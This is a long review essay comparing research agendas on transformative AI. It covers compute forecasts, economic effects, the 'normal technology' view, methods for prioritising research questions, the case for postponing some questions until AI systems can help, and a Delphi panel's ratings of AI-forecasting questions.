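The report considers four routes from AGI to ASI: making existing kinds of system larger, finding a new approach to AI, combining many AI agents into a collective, and using AI to improve AI. Each route has possible obstacles, or "frictions", such as running out of good training data. The report's research questions are largely about how much these frictions will slow progress.

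Genewein and colleagues split the forecasting problem into how much computing power will be available and what it will make possible. For the first part, they multiply three yearly trends. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. They call the combined quantity effective compute, because a better algorithm has the same effect as more hardware. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion in a decade.

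The weakest part of that calculation is spending, which would have to rise about 9,500-fold over the ten years. Genewein and colleagues therefore give a second version that leaves out spending growth and assumes only that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold annual fall, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Much of what only the richest companies can do with AI today would then become cheap, even if the best systems stopped improving. They call this "Cognitive Industrialization".

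The second part of the problem is much harder. If every equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, then tenfold growth in compute each year produces steady progress of one step a year. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold each year. If AI also speeds up AI research, the growth rate could increase for a time. Such growth normally reaches limits and levels off, but nobody knows where those limits are for AI research. Genewein and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI research is already done by AI systems, a fairly modest project that could greatly improve forecasts.

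Most of their questions test their assumptions. Someone who expects AI to stall near human level would want to know about the same frictions. The report is less helpful on when the rest of society will feel the effects, because it leaves out forecasts about robots and legal restrictions.

It also has an unusual way of keeping up to date. Its opening page includes a request for AI assistants that summarise it to report what researchers have since learned about its questions. The quality of those updates will depend on the assistant, but they don't require its authors to find time for new editions, as updates to the 2015 survey did.

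### The economics of transformative AI

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) is the main agenda on AI's effects on work and income. It lists nine "Grand Challenges": growth, innovation, income distribution, who holds decision-making power, geoeconomics (the use of economic strength for political ends, for example through sanctions), the quality of information, AI safety, people's well-being, and managing the transition.

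The agenda defines transformative AI by its effect on the economy, so a highly capable system that no business used would not count. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, AI qualifies if it raises growth in total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour, capital and other inputs. If it normally grew by 1 per cent a year, the threshold would be 3 to 5 per cent.

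Some of the questions, such as whether large shops will gain an advantage over small ones, apply to AI already in use. Others, such as what would give people a sense of purpose, apply only if machines can do nearly all work. A third group concerns the transition between the two, including how to prepare for sudden mass unemployment.

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's 2024 draft, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, explains why economists should reconsider some old assumptions. Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among shopkeepers, carpenters and farmers, who often can't put it into words. If AI can collect and use such knowledge cheaply, this argument for spreading economic decisions among many people becomes weaker. A more centralised economy might then be more efficient but might also reduce people's freedom.

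The draft also contains a list of things to measure, in seven groups:

- what goes into AI, including computing power, staff, energy and raw materials
- what AI systems and robots can do, and how easily they replace human labour
- productivity, economic growth, wages and employment
- share prices, energy prices and interest rates, which may reveal what investors expect
- new industries, and turnover among existing companies
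- the share of national income that goes to workers, and inequality between people
- trade prices, and income gaps between countries

Several of these indicators are useful only in combination. If AI reduces the demand for a certain kind of worker, employers may cut wages rather than jobs, so unemployment figures alone could miss the change. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't expect any single number to mark the arrival of transformative AI. One proposal is to look for AI that can do 80 per cent of human tasks, but they point out that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 per cent of the tasks people did in 1800, and people moved on to other tasks. Another proposal is to wait until output grows by 30 per cent a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than three years. Growth that fast would be hard to miss, but it would come too late to serve as a warning.

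A strength of the agenda is that most of the measurements would be useful whether AI progresses quickly or slowly, but they may be hard to get. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, expect current economic statistics to show few signs of a transformation. For example, if people replace a paid legal service with free advice from an AI system, measured output could fall even though they are better off. Researchers may therefore need better statistics before they can answer several of the nine challenges.

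The economists treat safety mostly as a matter of incentives. A developer that gets ahead by cutting corners keeps much of the profit, while everyone shares the risk, much as a factory's neighbours share its pollution. Economists have long studied such problems. In the draft, they also ask when the chance of much greater wealth would justify some risk of human extinction, and when developers ought to slow down or stop. The last question is close to MIRI's agenda, although the economists don't assume the answer.

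Some questions have spread by copying, as happened with the lists of 2014 and 2015. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide its contributors keep updating, takes some of its open questions from the 2025 agenda and others from AI systems.

### Work published since July 2026

Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Korinek organised a public statement with the economist Tom Cunningham in July 2026. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), the signatories include sixteen Nobel laureates. They warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that they want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

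*We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 200 economists signed the statement. The title comes from Korinek, who says it is extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what will happen next. The signatures show that concern about AI has spread widely among economists. Like the open letter of 2015, the statement doesn't settle which research should come first.

Daron Acemoglu, a well-known sceptic of large productivity gains from AI, nevertheless told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that AI is likely to displace 10 per cent of jobs within a decade. Research on displaced workers therefore doesn't have to wait until economists agree about AI's effect on growth.

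*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (August 2026) traces the disagreement about growth to a few assumptions, including how many tasks AI can do, how much those tasks depend on work AI can't do, how quickly businesses adopt and reorganise around AI, and whether AI speeds up innovation. Each can be its own research project. Asking economists for their overall growth forecasts would be less informative, since two of them could give the same number for opposite reasons.

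*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (September 2026) describes AI's economic effects so far as disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. It compares policies for sharing income at three stages: when AI is only a tool, when it fully automates some essential tasks, and when it automates all of them. Comparing policies by stage is a practical way to deal with uncertainty about how fast automation will proceed. A subsidy for low-paid workers might help a great deal at the first stage, but it could do little at the third if hardly anyone earned a wage. To choose between policies, a government would need to know which stage the economy has reached and how quickly it is moving to the next.

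### What to study if change takes decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind most of these agendas. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is similar enough to earlier technologies that we should expect it to follow the usual patterns of gradual adoption, unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. In slides with the same title, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

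On this view, researchers pay too much attention to what AI systems could do in a test and too little to what people do with them. Narayanan and Kapoor find it striking how little anyone knows about how criminals and other hostile groups use AI. The AI Incident Database collects cases from news reports, so it contains only cases that journalists noticed and considered worth publishing. Narayanan and Kapoor want more systematic monitoring of how people use AI and how it fails, joint studies by researchers who disagree, and clearer guidance from governments on which evidence would help them make decisions.

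Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of millions of drivers, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters have no comparable past cases or precise model for an AI catastrophe, so their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a funder should be wary of any ranking based on multiplying such a probability by the size of the disaster.

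But Narayanan and Kapoor make a forecast too. They expect change over decades, which requires putting AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. This is not inconsistent, because there are many past cases of technologies spreading and none of AI causing a global catastrophe. Their case therefore depends on whether AI belongs in that class, and the other agendas mostly assume that it doesn't. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects are not enough to show that AI belongs there, since a technology unlike any before it could also have gradual effects at first. It also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, but for nearly the opposite reason: because AI is abnormal, defenders can't safely slow down while attackers speed up.

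Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means limiting both the chance and the severity of harm when something goes wrong. Many of the measures they suggest, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, would help however AI develops. They admit that others, such as the open release of models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise pursuing those measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Both sides still need to work out what evidence should make a government change course, and whether it would come early enough.

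### The agendas compared

The agendas differ most in the speed they assume and in how much space they give to technical safety. None of them scores its questions individually.

| Agenda | Assumed speed of progress | Intended reader | Place of technical safety | Ranking or other order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe | Left open; superhuman at most important tasks likely this century | Scholars, policymakers and donors concerned with extreme risks | One chapter of nine | None, but gives signs of a good question |
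| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | Smarter than the smartest people, possibly in the 2020s or 2030s | US national security officials and governance researchers | The main danger, and the main reason for a halt | Rates scenarios and concentrates on the halt |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Perhaps a century of progress in a few years | People preparing for AGI | One challenge among many | Separates problems that can wait for AI's help from those that can't |
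| Genewein and colleagues | Effective compute up about tenfold a year if trends hold | Researchers in many fields, and their AI assistants | Secondary to the pace of progress | By route to ASI and by obstacle |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Very powerful AI possible soon, date uncertain | Economists and policymakers | One challenge of nine, mostly about incentives | None |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, for the Knight First Amendment Institute | Effects over decades | Policymakers | Less about capabilities, more about actual use | Favours measures that help whatever happens |

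A funder who doesn't know which of these speeds is right could start with questions whose answers matter at any of them, such as how AI is affecting wages and how much AI systems cost to train. Training costs affect the cases both for and against a halt.

MIRI's team lists the trend in computing requirements as a research question because governments can monitor a few enormous data centres more easily than thousands of small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that monitoring will become impractical as training gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years, few enough to hide in an ordinary building. A halt that restricted only chips would then become harder to enforce every year. It might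 last longer if it also slowed research on algorithms, but inspectors would find that research much harder to monitor than chips.

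## Arguments about which questions should come first

The most common argument is that the agendas' questions should be ranked by multiplying each one's importance, tractability and neglectedness. Other arguments are about whether broad strategy should come before detailed policy, and whether some questions should wait until AI systems can help answer them.

### Why the three factors multiply

In Cotton-Barratt's version each factor is a ratio:

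- importance = good done ÷ per cent of the problem solved
- tractability = per cent of the problem solved ÷ per cent increase in resources
- neglectedness = per cent increase in resources ÷ extra researcher

When the three terms are multiplied, "per cent of the problem solved" and "per cent increase in resources" cancel out. This leaves the good done per extra researcher, which is what a funder wants to know.

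Suppose that solving 1 per cent of a problem does 50 units of good, and that a 1 per cent increase in resources solves another 0.2 per cent of it. If 20 people already work on the problem, one more adds 5 per cent to the field and does 50 × 0.2 × 5 = 50 units of good. If 200 people already work on it, one more adds only 0.5 per cent and does 5 units of good.

If R is the amount of work already under way, one extra unit raises it by a fraction 1/R, so neglectedness is proportional to 1/R. If tractability stays the same as the field grows, the returns are logarithmic, so every doubling of the work solves the same share of the problem. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then achieves as much as going from 100 to 200.

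The equation follows from the definitions, but the three estimates could be wrong, and so could the assumption that tractability stays constant.

### Where the product misleads

The product scores each question separately, which works badly when two answers are useful only together. Suppose a treaty to slow AI development would do 100 units of good, and that to write it, diplomats need to know both whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre and what inspections rival governments would accept. If there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody else will answer the second question, answering the first is worth 50 units. If the chance is 10 per cent, it is worth 10. The first question's score therefore depends on how likely other people are to answer the second. A funder who scores them separately might reject both, even if funding them together would be an excellent use of money.

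Thresholds cause a different problem. If a study needs five people, adding the first four achieves nothing, so the fifth appears to produce the whole result. The formula also fails for a question nobody has studied, because R is zero and 1/R is infinite. In practice people assume a small amount of existing work, and the score then depends heavily on that assumption.

Some problems also have a limit on how much anyone can solve now. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a post about rough calculations of importance, tractability and neglectedness, gives the example of allocating resources in space. The stakes could include many galaxies and hardly anyone works on the problem, so a default guess about tractability produces an enormous score. But the part that researchers can usefully work on today may be tiny. The post suggests scoring only that part, so if a thousandth of the problem is accessible,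 the importance score should cover only that thousandth.

Finally, an answer may go unused. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson accept that there may already be enough useful knowledge about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), but too few people willing and able to act on it. In that case, money would do more good if spent on persuading influential people. A simple fix is to multiply the score by the chance that somebody acts on the answer, which is close to a value-of-information estimate. An answer with a 2 per cent chance of being used would then score lower than one a tenth as good with a 50 per cent chance.

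### The case for strategy first

In 2017 the main argument about order was that broad questions were delaying work on narrow ones. The EA Forum entry *Disentanglement research* credits Carrick Flynn with coining that term for sorting out ideas in a field whose central concepts, questions and methods are still poorly defined. Flynn introduced it in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* while managing the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute.

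For example, someone has to break down the question of whether AI developers should publish their research before researchers can study it. It contains at least three narrower questions: how much publication helps rivals catch up, how often outsiders find dangerous mistakes in published work, and whether a leading developer with a smaller lead would be less willing to pause. Researchers can study the first two with records of past publications and the third with interviews or a model of competition.

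Flynn thought one person's progress on this might create work for dozens or hundreds of others. Few people were doing it full time, and the only good sign of talent he knew of was having already done it well. He had tried it himself and said he had not succeeded.

Flynn also argued that most policy work should wait, because it was unclear whether governments should set up national AI laboratories, hold developers strictly liable for accidents, or tighten intellectual property law for machine learning. A wrong choice would be hard to undo, since legislators rarely pass a law and then its exact opposite, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. He advised most people who wanted to contribute to spend the meantime building their skills and moving into positions of influence, so that they could act quickly once the direction was clear.

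Rozendal and colleagues developed this into a more general model in 2019. They distinguish research on values (what to aim for), strategy (how best to achieve a high-level goal) and tactics (how to carry out the strategic plan). For example, a strategist might decide how to divide money between AI and other existential risks, while a tactical researcher might study how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments. Strategy research includes working out which parts of the world matter to a plan, what different actions would cause, how to combine actions into plans, and which plan to prefer. Convergence Analysis' *Four components of strategy research* later broke this work down further, starting with mapping the space.

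In the 2019 model, the total value of research at each level follows an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first, because the questions are tangled and people are unsure about the level above. It speeds up as each result suggests several new projects. Eventually the big questions are answered or shown to be intractable, and extra effort does more good at the level below. The resulting rule is to "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". Rozendal and colleagues believed that this level was strategy.

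They add that strategy research is less likely to cause harm directly, because its recommendations are general and others have time to correct them before anyone acts. A badly planned approach to a government, by contrast, could for years make officials less willing to take a risk seriously. But strategy research can also do harm by revealing new dangers to malicious people, confusing decision-makers, or exaggerating uncertainty so much that careful people hold back while careless ones go ahead.

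### The reply that strategy needs cases

Outsiders often misunderstand how complicated organisations such as governments and AI companies work. For example, ten clever people with no medical experience could spend a month theorising about why hospitals are slow to adopt new equipment, and an experienced hospital manager might dismiss most of their ideas in ten minutes. If AI strategy depends on how ministries and companies behave, a researcher may learn more from working in one, or interviewing people who do, than from another year of conceptual analysis.

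The risk of doing harm is a weak objection to interviewing officials about how they make decisions. Rozendal and colleagues are right that premature lobbying could backfire, but researchers who ask questions without recommending anything run much less risk. Rozendal and colleagues also acknowledge that some facts, such as how receptive policymakers are, are hard to learn without contacting them.

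Progress is slow at both ends of the S-shaped curve, so the curve is consistent with opposite views of why years of strategy research have produced few specific results. A sceptic can conclude that most of the insights available from desk research have already been found, while a supporter can conclude that the field is still in its difficult early stage. The model includes no measurements that would distinguish the two. Rozendal and colleagues also had an interest in the optimistic reading, because they wrote partly to explain why Convergence, their own strategy research organisation, should exist.

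The model's "strategy first" advice applies to the next researcher, not to everyone. It still allows some work on tactics and even some action, since trying things out can expose mistakes in a strategy. Rozendal and colleagues accept that the case is weaker if dangerous AI may arrive soon, because strategic insights need time to build on one another and reach the people who could use them.

Resolving the conceptual questions before starting other work would have taken a long time. Eight years after Flynn's essay, MIRI's governance team still described many of its questions as one or two steps away from well-defined projects. It probably makes sense to alternate between conceptual work and case studies, doing enough conceptual work to choose a case, studying it, and then revising the concepts. Factual work, such as counting the money spent on AI research or recording what officials understand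 about AI, is useful under almost any strategy, so it can start before one is chosen.

### The case for postponing some questions

A more recent argument starts from the possibility that AI systems will soon do much of this research. *Which questions can’t we punt?*, an essay from February 2026, uses "punt" to mean postpone. Its argument has four steps:

1. There are more open questions about AI strategy than researchers have the capacity or time to answer.
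2. At some point, help from AI systems and wider human attention will greatly increase that capacity.
3. Research added today could then turn out to be worth orders of magnitude less, unless it is useful before that point or makes the AI help arrive sooner or work better.
4. Researchers should therefore concentrate on informing decisions that people will have to make before then.

The essay calls the time before the increase the early period. This period ends a month or two after the world's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's level, because the new capacity takes a little time to produce results. The essay's rough guess is that this will take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. It assumes that AI progress is continuous enough for small transformations to usually come before the corresponding large ones.

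This changes what neglectedness means. In the three-factor product, R is usually the work going on now. If the answer isn't needed for ten years, R should include all the work that people and AI systems will do by then. A question with three researchers today may look neglected and still receive plenty of attention before anyone has to act on it.

For topics that belong mainly to the later stages, the essay therefore argues that researchers should assume a question can wait unless they have a particular reason to think it can't. Most of these topics still include some work worth doing now.

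| Topic | Can probably wait | Worth some work now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker systems that could lead to good later rules |
| Alignment | Plans that assume superintelligence arrives in a world otherwise like today's | Risks from the systems that will come first |
| Coups | Defences against coups that only very powerful AI would make possible | Nearer-term seizures of power |
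| Space | How to divide up galaxies | Concepts and a little scoping work |
| Deals with AI systems | Exactly which goals would lead a misaligned AI to accept a deal | Whether AI systems able to make deals will arrive before people need them |
| AI welfare | How exactly companies should respond to an AI system's reports about itself | When AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and which early decisions would be hard to reverse |

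One essay gives the highest priority to questions about the next few years, including which jobs and institutions AI will affect first, which checks on power will stop working, and which useful kinds of automation people could speed up. It also recommends looking ahead to the middle of the transition, but not much further, because the choices multiply so quickly that long chains of reasoning become untrustworthy.

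Foundational questions are an exception. AI systems might learn to do research within existing concepts before they can invent better ones, and better concepts would make their later work more useful. Some of these questions may also need years of sequential thought that adding researchers can't shorten. The essay suggests a low-effort first attempt even at questions that look safe to postpone, in case they aren't.

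The essay partly agrees with Flynn and with Rozendal and colleagues, since all of them value conceptual work. But it rejects the idea of thinking hard about the whole future and starting with whatever will matter most in the end, because a very important question can still be a poor use of the next five years.

### How much postponement should count

In a comment on the essay, Toby Ord agreed that the argument would work if researchers could be certain which topics would later receive more than 100 times as much work, but he didn't think they could be. He said the extra research capacity might be inside a company that never applies it to the question, AI systems might improve more slowly at the kind of thinking required, or people might need the answer sooner than expected.

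To illustrate his argument, suppose the value of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the total work done, as with logarithmic returns, and that a unit done today is worth 1 if no more work follows. If the total is certain to grow a hundredfold before the answer is needed, today's unit is worth 0.01. If there is a 50 per cent chance of that growth and a 50 per cent chance of no increase, its expected value is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.505.

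Uncertainty therefore turns a hundredfold reduction into roughly a twofold one. If the best late-stage project would otherwise be more than twice as valuable as the best urgent one, it should still come first. Ord thinks differences of that size aren't especially rare. If the chance of the increase is 90 per cent, the value is about 0.11, which is a much stronger reason to wait but still well above 0.01.

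The same assumptions suggest how to divide a team. With logarithmic returns, a funder gets the most from a budget when the last researcher added to each topic does equal good. If two topics are equally important and one has a 50 per cent chance of being taken over by AI, that topic should get half as many people as the other, so a team of 33 would split 22 to 11. At a 90 per cent chance it would split 30 to 3, which is still more than a token effort on the late-stage topic.

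Ord acknowledges that he considers only two outcomes, no extra help or an overwhelming amount, though intermediate cases also matter. Suppose that no increase in help, a tenfold increase and a hundredfold increase are equally likely. If today's work is worth 1 with no increase, its expected value is (1 + 0.1 + 0.01) ÷ 3 = 0.37. Even modest help would remove most of the value of today's work, so the result depends mostly on the chance of no extra help.

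A supporter of postponement can object that the calculation gives an answer the same value whether or not AI help arrives. Early work on a late question is useful mainly in worlds where the help doesn't come, so the funder should ask how much good research could do in those worlds. If an answer would be worth three times as much there, because decision-makers would have nothing else to rely on, its expected value in the 50 per cent case rises to about 1.5, more than that of an equally good urgent question. If those worlds are so chaotic that nobody would listen, and the answer is worth only a third of the usual amount, its expected value falls to about 0.17. Ord agrees that considering those worlds separately is technically correct. He finds this easy enough within a project, where researchers can simply assume that no AI advice is coming, but harder when choosing between projects.

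The other disagreement is about how confident anyone can be that help from AI will arrive in time. People before the Industrial Revolution could have safely predicted that the world would be far better able to think about space travel by the time anyone reached the Moon. That comparison is persuasive for the question of how to divide up galaxies, because the technology that creates the problem would take a lot of research to develop. It is less persuasive for a coup by the leaders of an AI company, since the AI progress that would help researchers study the danger could also create it within months. Ord thinks confidence above 90 per cent is justified for some questions, but not many. He adds that outside researchers may not have access to the best tools, and that an idea may need years to spread before anyone will act on it.

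Preparation that involves more than thinking is even harder to postpone. AI might take only an afternoon to design a system for detecting new diseases, but people would still have to build the laboratories, train the staff and persuade governments to pay. If such work takes five years, the research has to be finished at least five years before the danger arrives.

### Can AI systems do this research yet?

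One of Ord's doubts is that AI systems could become good at engineering well before they are good at conceptual or philosophical work. Machine-learning researchers can often run an experiment and check the outcome, but AI strategy researchers have far fewer chances to do that.

An AI system has won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, so AI can already compete with people at estimating the probability of well-defined events. But *Which questions can't we punt?* argues that people are already reasonably good at forecasting a single quantity, and that such forecasts aren't enough to show where someone could intervene. A forecaster might correctly give an 80 per cent chance that a country will pass an AI law without knowing whether the law is good.

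There is reason to expect this gap to last for a while. Ord points out that reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding successful attempts, mostly improves skills where success can be verified and where companies care enough to do a lot of training. He thinks test scores have therefore become a poorer guide to abilities that the tests don't cover. Tournament questions eventually have known answers, but nobody can grade a proposed plan for the next decade until much of the decade has passed, and even then it is hard to know what a different plan would have achieved.

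A funder should therefore consider the type of question as well as when its answer is needed. AI systems are likely to help soon with large data-gathering projects and forecasts of the next few months, so people can postpone more of that work if no decision depends on it yet. It is riskier to leave AI systems to decide which outcomes to aim for, or whether a familiar concept still fits, even if the answer isn't needed for several years.

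## The Delphi study of forecasting questions and a 2026 agenda

Individuals and small teams made the arguments so far about which questions should come first. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues asked a panel of experts what researchers who forecast AI should study, then had the panel score the suggestions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues knew of no earlier research agenda for the field. They published a journal version, *Forecasting AI progress*, in 2021. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues at RAND published their own priorities for forecasting AGI, which they reached by argument rather than by survey.

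### How the panel worked

RAND also developed the Delphi method, originally for making forecasts. Experts usually answer each round anonymously, which makes it easier for a junior expert to disagree with a famous one, and for anyone to change their mind. But the rounds take a long time, and people drop out. Researchers have since used the method to set research agendas in medicine, art therapy and school counselling.

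Gruetzemacher and colleagues adapted it in four steps:

1. They invited 32 experts, and 15 answered four open questions: whether AI forecasting is or could be a well-defined research topic, which questions researchers should prioritise, which methods they should use, and which important topics they neglect.
2. Four facilitators merged repeated answers and grouped related ones into clusters.
3. The 15 experts could comment anonymously on the result in a shared document. They left only two minor comments.
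4. Twelve of the 15 rated 38 questions and 29 methods from 1 to 5, once for importance and once for feasibility. They could skip any item.

The study stopped there, so the panelists never saw the group's scores and revised their own. The last step was in effect a single survey about a list the panel had helped to write. Where the scores differ, further discussion might have brought them closer, or shown that people had read the question differently.

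### The highest and lowest ratings

The table shows the four questions that scored highest for importance and some of the others. The last column gives the product of the two ratings, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not calculate.

| Question | Importance | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to validate forecasts of AI progress | 4.62 | 3.84 | 17.7 |
| How to use forecasts to inform decision makers | 4.54 | 3.34 | 15.2 |
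| Which questions and targets matter for near-term decisions | 4.48 | 3.83 | 17.2 |
| Which performance metrics are relevant and most effective | 4.26 | 3.54 | 15.1 |
| How effective long-term forecasting can be | 4.10 | 2.13 | 8.7 |
| How to combine and report metrics | 4.09 | 4.31 | 17.6 |
| What impact language processing has on AI capabilities | 3.34 | 3.21 | 10.7 |
| Whether to measure AI by tasks or by abilities | 3.22 | 2.38 | 7.7 |
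| How to build a broader discipline for measuring AI progress | 3.00 | 3.09 | 9.3 |
| Whether there is a "minimum viable timeline" for planning | 3.00 | 2.50 | 7.5 |

No question averaged less than 3 for importance. This is unsurprising, since at least one expert had suggested each question. A low score means only that the panel considered other questions more important.

Validation came first because forecasters need to know which methods to trust long before the most important forecasts can be scored. A forecast that gives a 50 per cent chance of AI automating most office work by 2040 can't be scored until 2040. Researchers can check sooner whether the same method worked on old forecasts, or whether the forecaster's predictions for the next year or two came true. Both checks assume that accuracy carries over, from older technologies to AI or from short periods to long ones. Gruetzemacher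 and colleagues suggest testing this assumption with forecasts over five to ten years. They also suggest reanalysing the Tauri Group's collection of old technology forecasts, separating AI from the rest of computing.

The Delphi study describes validation as both the most important and the most feasible question, but its scores rank validation eighth for feasibility. The question of how to combine and report metrics ranked first.

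Multiplying the two ratings changes the order considerably. Combining metrics rises from fourteenth for importance to second overall, while informing decision makers falls from second to ninth. The effectiveness of long-term forecasting (more than five years ahead) falls from joint twelfth to thirty-fifth. Seven of the nine people who rated its importance gave it at least 4, so its low overall rank reflects doubts about whether anyone can answer it.

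### How much of the order is chance

Eight people rated the importance of validation, and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.74. The standard error of the mean is therefore about 0.26 (0.74 divided by the square root of 8), which is roughly how much the mean would typically vary if the researchers had drawn a different eight from a large pool of similar experts. The question about informing decision makers also had eight raters and almost the same standard deviation. Its mean was 0.08 lower, less than a third of one standard error, and that difference is too small to justify ranking either question above the other.

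A 95 per cent range for validation's score starts at about 4.0, and 17 of the 38 questions scored at least that high. Validation therefore probably belongs in the upper half of the list, but the study can't show that it belongs at the top. Some larger differences are much more reliable. For example, the gap in feasibility between validation and long-term forecasting is 1.71, about four times its standard error.

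The rankings are also uncertain because some raters skipped questions. Usually between seven and eleven people rated a question's importance, and they weren't always the same people. If the four raters who skipped the validation question had each given it 3, its mean would have been 4.08 and it would have ranked fourteenth, but they might equally have given it 5. Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried to correct for the missing scores but judged their corrections inadequate.

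### Who answered, and who wrote the list

The 15 respondents were five academics, four people from industry, four from nonprofits and two from government. Five of the 15 had never published on the topic but had helped to develop forecasting platforms such as prediction markets. All 17 people who did not reply had published on it, so the panel had a larger share of practitioners than the invited group. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that a different sample would have changed the broad results, but with so few raters there is no good way to check.

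The panel also came from a fairly small circle. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, also called *Forecasting AI Progress*, most of the 15 were members of "this community". LessWrong users have long discussed the risks of advanced AI, which may have affected the ratings. For example, the panel gave 4.17 for importance to a question about "information hazards", or harm that could come from publishing a forecast, which a panel of labour economists might not have suggested.

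The facilitators also had a lot of influence. They ordered the clusters mainly by how many answers related to each, which showed the raters what was popular before they scored anything. They shortened the suggestions to as few words as possible and acknowledge that this removed nuances. A copying error left the question at the top of the list, "What are the most important forecasting targets?", off the rating form, so the study has no score for what was probably one of the panel's most common suggestions.

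Building a broader discipline for measuring AI, comparable to the psychology of intelligence testing, tied for the lowest importance score at 3.00. But in the list of methods, combining measurements into metrics for comparison with humans scored 4.20. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the two items address the same problem and may have scored differently because of how they were worded.

General questions also tended to score higher than specific ones. The question about the most probable scenarios for AI development scored 4.11, while a narrower question in the same cluster, about new applications of AI, scored 3.41. Two experts can both rate a broad question 5 while having different studies in mind, so merging several narrow suggestions into a broad one may raise the score without increasing agreement about what research to do.

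The panel didn't design studies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote the specific proposals themselves, drawing on their own expertise:

- have doctoral students in AI answer the same questions as the users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, and compare the results
- ask policymakers which past forecasts would have helped them
- predict scores on a language test from the size of the largest model and the largest dataset
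- study how weather and disaster forecasters communicate probabilities

They advise newcomers to begin with literature reviews, which need few resources. They also warn people without survey experience not to practise on AI experts, who are so few that repeated requests could tire them and make them stop answering.

### Ratings of forecasting methods

In the first round, about 60 per cent of the suggestions about methods involved statistical models, 25 per cent involved human judgement, and 15 per cent combined the two. Participants also tended to rate statistical models above human judgement, although they rated the combined methods highest.

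| Method | Importance | Feasibility | Importance raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid methods (statistics and judgement) | 4.52 | 3.78 | 6 |
| Identifying clear and effective forecasting targets | 4.29 | 3.67 | 7 |
| In-depth analysis of specific questions | 4.19 | 4.17 | 8 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 4.40 | 6 |
| Delphi studies | 3.69 | 4.29 | 7 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 3.71 | 8 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 | 8 |
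| Role-play games | 2.91 | 4.38 | 9 |
| Calibration training | 2.79 | 3.98 | 7 |

A hybrid forecast might combine the trend in a test score with experts' judgment about whether anything is about to disrupt it. Hybrids scored highest, based on six ratings (a footnote in the paper gives the number as two), but their lead of 0.45 over extrapolation is about one standard error. Extrapolation's lead of 1.08 over tournaments is about twice its standard error, which is better evidence of a real preference. Opinion on prediction markets was deeply split, with a standard deviation of 1.59 on a five-point scale.

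The usual example of successful extrapolation comes from chess. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line, correctly predicting that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess has a single rating scale for both people and programs, but few other areas of AI have a comparable measure. A language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, but forecasters can't easily tell from this error what work the model will be able to do. The hard part of extrapolation is finding a measure that has enough past data and matters to decision-makers.

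### RAND's five priorities

Sarma and colleagues set out their priorities as a request for proposals. Language models drafted most of the text from the lead researcher's outlines, at first GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5. Reviewers found citations to papers that didn't exist, misattributed quotations, outdated facts and claims that sounded more certain than their sources. Before publication, each co-author independently checked every reference. This should catch most false citations, but it is less likely to reveal a topic that all three models overlooked, because the reviewers would have had to think of it themselves. The team says it watched for shared blind spots and found no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in one direction.

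Sarma and colleagues begin their agenda with adversarial validation, in which outsiders look for flaws in the models behind influential forecasts. One such model is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors, which estimates the computing power needed to train transformative AI by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. They want independent researchers to reproduce such models, build competing models with different structures, compare the models' assumptions, and look for scenarios in which the predictions fail. They also want sensitivity analysis, which shows how much a forecast changes when one assumption changes.

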